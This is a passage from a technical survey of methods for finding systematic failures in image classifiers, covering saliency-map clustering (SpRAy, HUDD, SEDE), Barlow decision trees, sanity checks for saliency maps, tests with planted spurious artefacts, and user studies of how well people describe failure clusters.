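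Several methods for repairing a classifier require labels showing which training images contain the misleading feature, but such labels rarely exist. The researchers therefore asked how well SpRAy's clusters could supply them.

For four of the five datasets, the researchers built two versions with 1,000 images each. The misleading feature matched the class so closely that the smallest groups had only 10 of the 500 images in their class. The fifth dataset, microscope images of ovarian follicles, was already small, so they used it unchanged. Its smallest groups had more than 100 images.

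| Dataset | Misleading feature | Versions with usable labels | Correct labels in the smaller groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | Background brightness | 2 of 2 | 82% to 100% |
| Smiling faces | Opacity of a watermark | 1 of 2 | 20% and 58% |
| Blond hair | Gender | 0 of 2 | None |
| Breast cancer tissue | Colour cast from the hospital's equipment | 1 of 2 | 82% |
| Follicles | Size of the follicle | 1 of 1 | 63% and 76% |

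SpRAy's labels were consistently accurate only for the artificial images of squares. For smiling faces, the overall accuracy was misleading. SpRAy labelled about 94% of the 500 faces in one class correctly, but only 6 of the 30 faces it put in the smaller group belonged there, and it missed the group's other 4 members.

Even these results took a lot of manual work. Standard algorithms almost never produced usable clusters from the maps, so the researchers plotted the maps in two dimensions and drew the boundaries by hand. They had to try many settings, and the most important was which network layer the maps came from. They also knew what they were looking for, and doubt that someone who didn't could have found the same clusters.

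They also couldn't tell from the maps whether the clustering would succeed. Maps that were easy to read didn't necessarily lead to good clusters for the faces, while maps of poorer visual quality worked well for the squares.

In one dataset, SpRAy separated tissue images that had a black bar across them, and in another it grouped faces by background colour instead of gender. Delzer and Bender count both as failures because SpRAy didn't group the images by the feature they aimed to label. An engineer looking for unknown problems might still want to know about the black bar, which happened to appear in only one class.

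The test was also much harder than the horse example. A fifth of the horse photographs had the copyright tag, whereas every face had a watermark and only its opacity varied. The study therefore doesn't contradict the original finding. But an engineer looking for systematic failures often wants to find a small group of unusual images, and the 2026 results are the better guide for that.

### HUDD, which clusters only the errors

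*Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2020) presents HUDD, a method developed with IEE, a company that makes car sensors. Safety standards require carmakers and their suppliers to identify the situations in which a system may be unsafe. Engineers usually do this by looking through all the images on which the network failed, which is slow and error-prone. HUDD sorts the failed images before engineers look at them, and doesn't use images that the network got right.

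It uses LRP maps of the network's internal layers instead of maps of the pixels. The map of a convolutional layer has an entry for each position in each feature map. In one layer of AlexNet, the network Fahmy and colleagues used for most of their tests, there are 169 positions in each of 256 feature maps, or 43,264 entries. The map therefore records which units contributed to the answer as well as where, and an internal layer may already have filtered out much of the background.

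For each layer, HUDD first rescales the maps so that all their values lie between 0 and 1:

H̃ = (H − min) ÷ (max − min)

The minimum and maximum are taken over the maps of all the misclassified images. HUDD then calculates the Euclidean distance between every two images a and b:

distance(a, b) = √( Σ (H̃_a − H̃_b)² )

where the sum runs over all the entries of the two maps. A set of 5,371 errors has about 14.4 million such pairs.

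The clustering is hierarchical and uses Ward linkage. Each image starts as its own cluster, and the algorithm repeatedly merges the two clusters whose merger adds least to the variation within clusters. If five maps had the values 1, 2, 3, 10 and 11, the successive mergers would add 0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 86.7. The last merger adds so much more variation than the others that it makes sense to stop at two clusters.

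Real data seldom have such an obvious stopping point, so HUDD calculates a weighted distance for each possible number of clusters K:

WICD = (1 ÷ K) × Σ_j (share of images in cluster j) × (average distance within cluster j)

It picks the number of clusters at which this measure stops falling noticeably, then repeats this for the other layers and keeps the layer with the lowest WICD.

This method may not choose the layer with the most coherent clusters. The shares add up to 1, so the sum is already an average, and dividing it by K lowers the value for layers with many clusters even if those clusters are no tighter. Distances also grow with the number of entries, so the lowest value may belong to a small layer. For the same typical difference per entry, two maps are 3.25 times as far apart in a layer with 43,264 entries as in one with 4,096.

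The clusters for a network that classifies a driver's gaze into eight directions are easy to interpret. Some contain eyes whose pupils are barely visible, and others contain eyes looking close to the boundary between two directions. In one cluster, the eyes look straight ahead, which isn't one of the eight directions. The network gave various wrong answers for these images, but their saliency maps were similar enough to be grouped together. More photographs wouldn't solve this problem, because the network needs a ninth class.

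### How much is left to inspect, and whether the clusters make sense

Fahmy and colleagues tried HUDD on six networks. Four used simulated images of eyes or heads, and two used real photographs, one of traffic signs and the other of faces with or without glasses. The table shows how many images an engineer would see if they looked at five from each cluster. The last column gives the result of a check against the simulator's settings, which was possible for three of the networks.

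| Network's task | Errors | Clusters | Images to inspect | Share of errors | Clusters with a plausible cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 5,371 | 16 | 80 | 1.5% | 13 of 15 |
| Open or closed eyes | 506 | 14 | 70 | 13.8% | 8 of 14 |
| Head pose | 1,580 | 17 | 85 | 5.4% | 15 of 17 |
| Facial landmarks | 1,554 | 71 | 355 | 22.8% | Not checked |
| Glasses | 838 | 14 | 70 | 8.4% | Not checked |
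| Traffic signs | 2,317 | 20 | 100 | 4.3% | Not checked |

The paper lists 16 clusters for gaze direction but counts only 15 in the check. The network for facial landmarks has the most clusters because HUDD clustered the errors for seven parts of the face separately. This network estimates positions instead of choosing a class, so the method isn't limited to classifiers.

The shares range from 1.49% to 22.84%, but they depend heavily on the total number of errors. The number of images to inspect is a better measure of the work, and for five of the six networks it is between 70 and 100.

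An engineer who looks at only five images may not notice that a cluster is mixed. The gaze clusters contain 336 images on average. If a fifth of the images in such a cluster were misclassified for a different reason from the rest, five random images would include none of them about a third of the time. HUDD's software also produces an animation of each cluster, which can show 100 images a minute. At that speed, an engineer could view all 5,371 gaze errors, cluster by cluster, in under an hour.

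The check relied on the fact that a simulator records how it made each image, including the gaze angle and the position of the head. A cluster passed if it met these conditions:

1. At least one setting had no more than half the variance within the cluster that it had among all the errors.
2. The researchers had listed that setting in advance as a likely source of errors.
3. The cluster's average for that setting was close to, or in some cases below, a value they had listed as unsafe.

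In all, 36 of the 46 clusters passed. The researchers inspected the other ten and found plausible causes for them too, such as visible white teeth, which appeared in none of the head-pose network's training images. This is weaker evidence, because someone who looks at a group of pictures for long enough will usually find something they share.

The third condition is also rather lenient. The boundaries between gaze directions are usually 45 degrees apart, and an average counted as close if it was within 11.25 degrees of one. Half of the angles between two such boundaries meet this condition, so a cluster that varied little in gaze angle could easily have met it by chance.

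A more serious limitation is that the check compares errors only with other errors. Every image in a HUDD cluster is misclassified, so the cluster's error rate is always 1 and the engineer learns nothing from it. The engineer needs to know the network's error rate on all images with the same property, including those it classifies correctly.

A cluster found by HUDD can look the same whether the network's error rate on that kind of image is high or low. Suppose a cluster contained 60 missed purses, all lying on tables. If the class had 100 photographs of purses on tables, the error rate for them would be at least 60%, about twice the base rate of 31%. If it had 400 and the network missed no others, the error rate would be 15%, about half the base rate.

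No engineers took part in the evaluation, and Fahmy and colleagues left a user study to future work. Their results therefore show that the images in most clusters share a measurable property, but not that an engineer who looked at five of those images would identify it.

### SEDE, which writes the rules

Two years later, the same group concluded that reading the clusters by eye was still error-prone. Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2022), in *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events in DNN-based safety-critical systems*, give the example of a cluster in which every driver's face is turned to the left. An engineer might notice this but overlook that the network fails only when the light also comes from a particular angle. Their new method, SEDE, uses a simulator to produce a written rule for each cluster:

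1. Use HUDD to cluster the real photographs on which the network failed.
2. For each cluster, search for simulator settings that produce images belonging to it. The search favours varied images, because otherwise they might all share something irrelevant, such as blue eyes.
3. Search for further images that belong to the cluster and that the network gets wrong.
4. Search for similar images that the network gets right.
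5. Learn rules that separate the failing images from the passing ones.

The searches use evolutionary algorithms, which repeatedly alter and combine the best settings found so far. The fourth step adds a comparison with passing images, which HUDD lacks. If blue eyes are as common in the passing images as in the failing ones, eye colour can't separate the two groups and should be left out of the rule.

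In its last step, SEDE uses a rule-learning algorithm called PART. PART grows part of a decision tree, turns the leaf that covers the most images into a rule, removes those images and starts again with the rest. A rule might be that the network fails when the head is turned more than 60 degrees and the light comes from an angle above 45 degrees. In tests on networks for head pose and facial landmarks, accuracy dropped by up to 80% under the conditions in the rules.

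Such a rule is much like a path in a Barlow tree, but its thresholds already have names and units, so no annotator has to interpret them. An engineer can also set the simulator to the rule's values and generate as many new test images as needed.

However, SEDE can describe only what the simulator controls. Some of HUDD's clusters for closed eyes contained narrow, almond-shaped eyes, which the simulator had no setting for. At best, SEDE could have described such a cluster through other settings that happened to correlate with eye shape. Barlow's features come from a network trained on photographs, so they can represent things that nobody thought to include in a simulator.

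The failure rates behind the rules also measure different things. A Barlow leaf gives the error rate among the photographs in the dataset. SEDE searches first for failures and then for passes, so the proportion of failures among its images depends on how long each search ran. To get an error rate, an engineer would have to draw new images at random from the region that the rule describes. PART's rules also come in order, and each one after the first was learned only from images that the earlier rules didn't cover, so a later rule can be misleading when read alone.

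### When to cluster and when to grow a tree

Clustering is the natural choice when no readable features are available. Barlow's features come from a robust network trained on ImageNet, and there may be no comparable network for infrared images or microscope slides. The saliency maps used in clustering come from the network under inspection, so they are available for any type of image it accepts. Clustering also suits images with a standard layout, such as close-ups of eyes, because the same problem tends to show up in the same part of the map.

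Clustering saliency maps is less suited to failures caused by a missing feature, such as a purse's buckle, because the maps then have no shared region to highlight. HUDD did find the eyes with a barely visible pupil, but in a close-up of an eye the pupil can only be in one place.

A decision tree is better when an engineer needs to know how much a problem matters. It includes correctly classified images as well as errors, so each leaf has an error rate. The engineer can also apply its thresholds unchanged to new images. If a suitable simulator exists, SEDE gives thresholds with readable names, but few tasks outside engineering have one.

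An engineer who has only clusters can still calculate an error rate. Once someone has named a cluster, such as "purse on a table", annotators or an object detector can count the correctly classified images with the same property. The error rate would then show whether the classifier has trouble with purses on tables or the dataset just has a lot of them.

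## What a highlighted region can hide or wrongly suggest

Both Barlow and the clustering methods depend on someone looking at saliency maps. Even a careful reader can be misled, because a map may leave out something the classifier uses or highlight something it doesn't.

### The same place, different properties

A saliency map shows where a feature responds, but not what it responds to. Singla and colleagues found that ResNet-50 misses 68% of hogs when a feature they named "pinkish animal" responds weakly, compared with 33% of all hogs. A highlighted hog would fit that name, but it would fit a feature for bare skin or for the shape of a pig just as well. These three readings would call for new photographs of dark hogs, hairy hogs and hogs seen from unusual angles, respectively.

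The problem is common, since 15 of the 44 feature names in the paper's appendix mention a colour. An engineer can easily check whether such a name is accurate by changing the colours of a few photographs and running them through the robust network again. If the feature's value hardly changes, the feature doesn't respond to colour.

Different features can also highlight the same place. Four features, for tiger cats, chihuahuas, impalas and samoyeds, have names that mean roughly "close-up face". Some of them probably respond to something more specific than a face, but the highlighted location doesn't show this.

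A highlighted region can cover several objects without showing which one the feature responds to. In an example from Singla and Feizi, the region covers both a cougar and some wires, and only the feature attack suggested that the feature responds to the wires. The map's grid is so coarse that a thin wire and the animal behind it can easily fall in the same cell.

### Properties without an outline

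Blur, dim light and graininess can affect a whole photograph. A decision tree can still use a feature that responds to them, because it needs only the feature's average value, but the feature's map is harder to interpret. Suppose a feature for dim light has a value of 0.50 in 48 of the map's 49 cells and 0.52 in the last. If the rescaling turns the lowest value into 0 and the highest into 1, one cell will be bright and the rest dark. The map then seems to point to a small object, although the feature responded almost evenly everywhere.

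An engineer could catch the mistake by checking the values before rescaling. The engineer can also calculate brightness and sharpness directly and add them to the tree's features, so nobody has to recognise them on a map.

### Reading a map for something that isn't there

In Barlow's appendix, 43 of the 44 rules concern a weakly activated feature, so an annotator who has learned what the feature means still has to judge what is missing from the misclassified images.

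To support the name "buckle", Singla and colleagues show the photographs with the highest values next to randomly selected failures from the leaf, none of which has a visible buckle. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because if only a fifth of purses had buckles, six chosen at random would include none about 26% of the time, whether or not the classifier had failed on them.

An annotator needs photographs from all four of these groups. The counts again assume 1,300 purses.

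| | Classified correctly | Misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1456 low | 358 | 257 |
| Feature 1456 high | 541 | 144 |

Comparing the rows shows whether the name fits the rule. If it does, buckles should be much rarer in the top row. Comparing the two groups in the top row shows what else separates failures from successes when the feature is low, such as an unusual shape or a cluttered background. Annotators should judge the photographs without knowing which group each came from.

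The value can be low even when a buckle is present, because the feature is an average over 49 cells and so depends on how large the buckle appears. A buckle that fills four cells with a response of 10 gives a value of 0.82, above the threshold of 0.3641. From twice as far away, the same buckle might fill only one cell, which gives 0.20 and puts the photograph in the "no buckle" leaf. The classifier may then be failing because the purse is small. Size could matter for other rules too, since five of the 44 names mention a close-up. Shadows, odd angles and unfamiliar designs can also make the robust network respond weakly to a buckle that a person would easily see.

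A saliency map from the inspected classifier can't highlight a feature that is missing from the image, even when the classifier's reliance on that feature caused the error. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a network that learned to rely on a patch planted in its training images. When the network misclassified a test image without the patch, Grad-CAM could not highlight the cause. The researchers found the patch by computing maps for the training images that had influenced the network's answer.

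*Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) points out that the errors in a slice may come from one misleading cue, from several, or from a lack of evidence for the right class.

### A feature that accompanies the cause

A feature may have nothing to do with why the classifier fails, even if an annotator has named it correctly and it is weak in the images the classifier gets wrong. This is a particular risk in Barlow, because the features come from a separate robust network.

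The monastery rule, for example, corresponds to about 280 photographs with little greenery, of which 178 were misclassified, and 1,020 others, of which 324 were misclassified. If greenery had no effect on the classifier, but it misclassified 90% of interiors and 30% of exteriors, the following invented mix of photographs would produce the same result.

| | Interiors | Exteriors | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
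| Little greenery | 157 | 123 | 178 |
| More greenery | 30 | 990 | 324 |

The decision tree would find the greenery feature, and the feature's saliency maps would correctly highlight trees and lawns. But adding exteriors with varied backgrounds would not help, because the classifier needs more interiors. An engineer who thought of this explanation could compare error rates on exteriors with and without greenery. If the rates were the same, greenery would not be the cause.

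Singla and colleagues leave causal studies to future work. Stronger evidence comes from changing the photographs, for example by corrupting the highlighted regions, and checking whether the classifier's predictions change.

### Does the map depend on the classifier?

Maps of a class score come from the classifier under inspection, but they may not reflect what it has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two randomization tests to check this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*.

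One test replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so its maps should look very different from the original maps. The other test shuffles the training labels and trains a new network until it has memorised more than 95% of them. This network can only guess on new images, so its maps should also differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

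The plain gradient, which measures how much the class score changes with each pixel, passed both tests, and so did Grad-CAM. Guided backpropagation, which passes back only positive gradients, failed. Its maps for an image of a junco, a small bird, barely changed when every layer of the network had been randomized. They also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use a trained network.

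Integrated gradients adds up gradients over a series of images, from a blank one to the original, and multiplies the sum by the pixel values. The bird's outline remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, but by then the pattern of positive and negative values was unrelated to that of the original map. The outline survives because of the multiplication. In an image of a handwritten digit, for example, if the background pixels are zero, the product is zero there whatever the network does, so the map takes the shape of the digit.

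Grad-CAM's success depended partly on how the researchers compared the maps. Its maps for one network stayed about as close to the originals as guided backpropagation's maps did when measured by structural similarity (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch.

Barlow's maps would completely fail a test of whether they depend on the inspected model's weights. The map of feature 1456 would be exactly the same if the inspected ResNet-50 had random weights, because the map is computed from the robust network instead. It could still describe the photographs correctly.

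Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) argue in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that randomization tests are a poor way to rank saliency methods. Binder had helped develop LRP, which does badly on these tests. The researchers found that LRP and guided backpropagation nevertheless did better than the plain gradient at predicting how blurring part of an image changes the classifier's output.

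They trace part of this conflict to the formula for SSIM. For patches A and B of two maps, it is

(2μ_A μ_B + C₁) ÷ (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) × (2σ_AB + C₂) ÷ (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

where μ is a patch's mean, σ² its variance, σ_AB the covariance of the two patches, and C₁ and C₂ small constants. Two maps of unrelated noise have a covariance of about zero. With variances of 0.04 and a C₂ of 0.0009, the second factor is then only 0.011. A method that produced pure noise would therefore pass with an excellent score.

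Randomizing the upper layers also leaves part of the network intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a smooth lake, the random layers above them receive no information about it, and a faithful map should still leave it dark. In a ResNet, connections that skip layers preserve even more of the original computation. Binder and colleagues randomized single layers of a ResNet-34 and found that its class scores still correlated with the original ones, so its saliency maps should also be similar.

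The result can also depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted that object and passed the sanity check.

Researchers still use the test, sometimes with caution. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) treats it as a supplement to other diagnostics and cites its shortcomings. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) compared its own maps of 100 ImageNet photographs with maps from a completely random network. The highlighted regions overlapped by 4% on average (shared area divided by combined area). The method therefore does more than detect edges, but scattered random specks would also overlap very little. A map can pass the test without being right, and failing it is a reason for suspicion but not proof of error.

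### Classifiers with a known fault

A more direct test uses classifiers that rely on a cue the researchers added to the training images. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and recognise ten dog breeds. They altered the training images of one class by adding a small text tag or vertical stripes, or by blurring the background.

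To check whether a network relied on the artefact, the researchers added it to images that the network had put in other classes. The network counted as reliant if it then moved more than 85% of these images to the altered class. A normal network had to move less than 10% of the images, for every class and artefact.

The researchers tested the plain gradient, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of several noisy copies of an image. They compared the maps using SSIM, and considered 0.2 to 0.4 weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and more than 0.75 high. The table gives the range across the four methods for the hand X-rays.

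| Measure | Maps compared | Desired score | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | Reliant network's map of an altered image, and a map of the artefact alone | High | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
| Cause for concern | Reliant and normal networks' maps of an unaltered image | Low | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |
| False alarm | Reliant and normal networks' maps of an altered image | Low | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |
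| False alarm, ground truth | Normal network's map of an altered image, and a map of the artefact alone | Low | 0.46–0.61 | Not given |

The methods highlighted the tag reasonably well in images that contained it. They did much worse with blur, even though it affected only the background and so had a definite location. Across all three tasks, no method scored above 0.35 on the known-signal measure for blur.

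The cause-for-concern measure represents an engineer who doesn't know about the artefact and looks only at images without it. For the tag, three of the four methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39 on hands, so the two networks' maps did differ. But an engineer usually has only one network and doesn't know what a normal map would look like. Two normal networks might also produce rather different maps, so a difference alone wouldn't reveal the fault.

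False alarms are the more serious problem, because normal networks' maps often highlighted the tag too. For dog breeds, the plain gradient of a normal network was slightly more similar to a map of the tag alone (0.76) than the gradient of a network that relied on the tag (0.71). An engineer who saw the tag highlighted could not have told whether the network relied on it.

Adebayo and colleagues also tested TCAV, which measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user supplies, and a method that ranks training images by how much they influenced an answer. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes if the user thought to test for them, but it struggled with blur even when the user tested for it. In a study with 200 people, participants who didn't know about the artefacts failed to clearly reject networks that relied on them, whichever method they used.

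These results don't apply directly to Barlow's maps, because all the networks tested were non-robust and the methods didn't include Grad-CAM or maps of single features.

### How far the Explainer Divergence reply goes

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) object to these measures in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*. When they replaced the saliency maps with pure noise, the known-signal measure was still 0.965, compared with 1.000 for ideal maps.

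The SSIM formula allows both this result and Binder's finding that noise has a very low SSIM, though they seem to conflict. If a map's values vary little compared with C₂, the second factor approaches 1 whatever the map contains. So an SSIM score is hard to interpret without a baseline for the same kind of map, which also weakens the evidence in the table above.

Cardozo and colleagues propose to measure how well a second classifier can recognise a reliant network from its maps:

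1. Train 100 networks that rely on an artefact and 100 that don't.
2. Produce maps from 70 networks of each kind, and train the second classifier to tell them apart.
3. Test it on maps from the remaining 60 networks.

The score is accuracy, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table shows results for integrated gradients on two sets of simple computer-generated shapes. The "unrelated" columns include only images without the artefact, from classes that had no connection with it.

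| Artefact | dSprites, all | dSprites, unrelated | 3dshapes, all | 3dshapes, unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.80 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stripe | 0.83 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Noise over the whole image | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

Saliency maps can therefore contain a lot of information about a fault, even a fault without an outline. But Cardozo and colleagues acknowledge that people often can't see that information, so their result is compatible with the failures in the 2022 user study.

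It also doesn't give an engineer a way to find an unknown artefact. The second classifier was trained on 140 networks with known labels, and all the reliant ones used the same artefact. Anyone who could build such a collection would already know what to look for. A more convincing test would train the second classifier on networks that rely on squares and check whether it recognised networks that rely on stripes. The reliant and normal networks were also trained on different images, so the second classifier may have detected that difference rather than reliance.

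### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

More recent work suggests that false alarms are a general problem. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell 4,800 cats from 4,800 dogs under three conditions. In one, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it helped identify dogs. In another, it appeared on half of each, so it was uninformative. In the last, there were no watermarks.

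The networks trained with the informative watermark did come to rely on it. The chance that they ranked a random dog as more dog-like than a random cat fell from 92% to 79% when the watermark no longer matched the class. The researchers then took the same test photographs with and without the watermark and calculated

relative importance = average importance in the watermark's area ÷ average importance in the whole image

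They did this for integrated gradients, two versions of LRP and two other methods. The ratio was about 1 without the watermark and about 2 with it, however the network had been trained. Depending on the method, the watermark's presence explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio, while whether it had been informative or uninformative during training explained only 2% to 3%. The watermark's importance was highest in networks trained without any watermarked images.

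Clark and colleagues conclude that these methods mainly highlight whatever stands out in an image. In a further test, they reversed the numerical coding of brightness, so that dark pixels had high values but the pictures looked the same, and retrained the networks. With one version of LRP, the watermark now lowered the importance of its area instead of raising it, while the other version still gave the watermark extra importance.

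They also tested lightness, a property without an outline, by darkening half of the animal photographs and brightening half of the vehicle photographs. The networks learned to use this difference. But four of the five methods gave lightness more importance in brighter images, whatever the network had learned.

The study was limited to one standard type of network and default settings, and it did not include Grad-CAM. It also used absolute values, which discard the sign, although the 2018 tests had shown that the sign can reveal whether a network is trained. Signed maps might therefore have separated the networks better.

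The findings weaken the common argument that the classifier must have used the copyright tag in the horse photographs because LRP highlighted it. LRP might have highlighted the tag anyway. But Lapuschkin and colleagues also edited the photographs and saw the classifier's answers change, which is better evidence. Their maps also depended on the classifier to some extent, since the neural network's maps of the same photographs did not form the same groups.

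Other recent results are more favourable:

- *H-Sets* (2026) correctly highlights a decoy patch next to a handwritten digit when the network relies on the patch. After Clark and colleagues' results, the method also needs to leave the patch dark for a network that ignores it.
- *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) combines maps from many images and detects planted shortcuts even when they appear in only a small share of them.
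- *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) divides images into blocks, ranks the blocks by importance and tests statistically whether the rankings differ between networks. A difference too small to see in one map may become clear this way, but the engineer needs other networks for comparison.

*Learn to Rank* (2026) shows that a map can mislead when it comes partly from another network. The researchers trained a program to produce maps for an ordinary image classifier. They then retrained the classifier with a white circle on every picture of sunglasses, and its accuracy on sunglasses with the circle rose to 100%. The program's first map missed the circle and highlighted ordinary features of the class. The highlighting moved to the circle only after the researchers adjusted the program to the retrained classifier, for up to five rounds.

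Researchers still have no agreed ranking of saliency methods. One popular benchmark replaces the most highlighted pixels with a neutral value, such as black or blur, and measures how far the class score falls. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) shows that the choice of this value favours some methods over others and can change which method ranks first even for a simple linear model.

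Asking people to rate the maps isn't a reliable alternative. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) notes that someone may reject a map that correctly highlights a shortcut because they expected it to highlight the object.

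## How often people describe failures correctly

The most direct way to judge a description of a failure is to check it against the classifier's behaviour on other images. Nobody did this for the Microsoft practitioners who tried Barlow. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) did it in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, for people who described clusters of photographs that two algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, had formed. These participants saw no saliency maps, but several other experiments have tested what people learn from them.

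### Domino, PlaneSpot and random errors

Both algorithms turn each image into a list of numbers and then fit a mixture model, which represents the images as overlapping clouds of points and estimates the centre and spread of each cloud. The model also uses the classifier's behaviour, so images end up in the same cluster if they look alike and the classifier behaves similarly on them.

Domino, which shares its name with the software library, represents each image by its CLIP embedding. It fits a mixture model to the embeddings, true labels and classifier's predictions, and returns the clusters where labels and predictions differ most. PlaneSpot uses the last hidden layer of the inspected network, along with the network's confidence in its answer. It ranks clusters by error rate times number of errors. This gives the same order as Barlow's importance value, which is error rate times error coverage,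 because error coverage is the number of errors divided by a fixed total.

For comparison, Johnson and colleagues also made clusters by drawing misclassified photographs at random. This imitates an engineer looking through an unsorted pile of errors.

### Checking 180 descriptions

The classifier was a ResNet-18 that identifies which objects appear in everyday photographs. The researchers chose five objects (airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli) and counted an error whenever the network missed one. The two algorithms and the random draw each supplied four clusters per object, for a total of 60.

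The 15 participants were computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning. Each described 12 clusters, and three people described each cluster, which produced 180 descriptions. Participants first saw 40 random photographs of the object. They then saw the 20 most typical photographs in the cluster, with a red border around each error. They wrote one description that fitted as many of the 20 as possible and marked the photographs it fitted. They did not know which algorithm had produced the cluster.

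The researchers then tested each description on a wider set of photographs:

1. They used CLIP to rank all the test photographs of the object by similarity to the description.
2. They looked through the top 80 and kept the first 40 that really matched, without knowing which ones the classifier had got wrong.
3. They compared the classifier's accuracy on these with its accuracy on 100 reference photographs, the ones most similar to a plain prompt such as "a photo of broccoli".

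A description counted as correct if

accuracy on the reference photographs − accuracy on the matching photographs > 0.2

This is twice the margin that Barlow requires for a leaf. The researchers found at least 15 matching photographs, the minimum needed, for 136 of the 180 descriptions.

| | Domino | PlaneSpot | Random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions tested | 44 | 41 | 51 |
| Correct descriptions | 32 | 20 | 18 |
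| Share correct | 73% | 49% | 35% |
| Photographs fitting the description, out of 20 | 12.9 | 12.8 | 8.8 |

The counts in the first two rows are worked out from the published percentages, standard errors and totals.

Only Domino did significantly better than random errors. PlaneSpot's lead over random errors could easily be due to chance, and it also depends on which descriptions the researchers could test. They had to drop 19 of PlaneSpot's 60 descriptions but only 9 of the 60 for random errors. If all the dropped descriptions were wrong, the shares of correct descriptions would be 53% for Domino, 33% for PlaneSpot and 30% for random errors.

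The percentages also depend on how the researchers measured accuracy. The network found broccoli in 88% of the reference photographs but in 58% of all the broccoli photographs. If it found broccoli in 65% of the photographs that matched a description, the description would therefore have counted as describing a failure, even though the network did better on those photographs than on broccoli photographs in general. When Johnson and colleagues used all the photographs of the object as the reference, the share of correct descriptions fell from 51% to 37%. When they also changed how CLIP searched for matches, the share rose to 68%. Domino came first and random errors last every time, so the order is more reliable than the percentages.

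### Why a tidy cluster misleads

For Domino and PlaneSpot, descriptions that fitted most of the photographs in a cluster were no more likely to be correct than descriptions in general. Of those that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions for these two algorithms. The number of matching photographs had a rank correlation of only 0.08 with the size of the accuracy gap, where 1 would mean that the two always rise together and 0 that they are unrelated.

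The likely reason is that the errors may come from a group on which the classifier does well, which also makes HUDD's clusters hard to judge. Domino and PlaneSpot use correctly classified images as well as errors, but they look for clusters with many errors, so they can leave out most of the group's correctly classified images. Suppose the network finds 85% of giraffes near trees and 83% of all giraffes. An algorithm could still return a cluster made up mostly of the giraffes near trees that the network missed. A participant would reasonably but wrongly describe the failure as "giraffes near trees".

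Participants also disagreed about what they saw. All three gave the same description for only 10 of the 40 clusters from Domino and PlaneSpot, including one that they all described as broccoli on pizza. For 12 clusters, all three descriptions were different. These counts may overstate the agreement, because the researchers treated two descriptions as equivalent if either of two annotators did. Of the 120 pairs of descriptions, 48 were counted as equivalent this way, but both annotators judged only 26 to be equivalent.

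Requiring a single description for each cluster may have added to the disagreement. In a pilot study without this rule, people often named two groups for one cluster, such as giraffes in silhouette or giraffes with a striped animal. If a cluster contains two kinds of failure, two people can each correctly describe a different one and still disagree.

### What carries over to saliency maps

The percentages don't apply to Barlow. The participants were students who described everyday objects for one network, and radiologists looking at X-rays might do better or worse. The students also had no saliency maps, which might have helped them choose between several things the photographs shared.

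Barlow is less prone to the giraffe problem, because its leaves include the images that the classifier got right. But the name an annotator gives a leaf may describe a different set of images from the one in the leaf. Suppose that all 615 purses in the "no buckle" leaf lack a buckle, and so do 285 of the purses outside it. If those 285 have the same error rate as the other purses outside the leaf, the error rate for all purses without a buckle is about 35%. That is only 4 points above the base rate, compared with 11 points for the leaf. The description "no buckle" would then greatly exaggerate the problem, even though the leaf's error rate was correct.

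People probably also disagree when they have saliency maps, since Barlow's crowd workers had them and still described some features very differently. An engineer should therefore not treat a good fit to the displayed photographs as evidence that a description is correct.

### Predicting what the classifier will do

If a map helps someone understand a classifier, that person should be able to predict its answers. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) found that LRP maps helped people notice some of the features a network responded to, but hardly helped them predict its answers for new images.

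*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) reports a larger experiment with 1,150 participants and three classification tasks. In each of three rounds, participants studied five photographs with the classifier's answers and saliency maps, then predicted its answers for seven new photographs without maps. Some participants instead saw no maps at all, and others saw uninformative maps, which were made without the classifier and marked whatever stood out in the photograph. The table shows the average share of correct predictions over the three rounds.

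| Map shown during training | Husky or wolf | Two families of leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Uninformative | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Plain gradient | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |

Grad-CAM helped a great deal with huskies and wolves, because that classifier relied on backgrounds such as snow or grass, and someone who sees the snow highlighted can guess the rule. The fox task is closer to the search for systematic failures, since the classifier had misclassified half of the photographs. None of the six kinds of map tested helped with that task.

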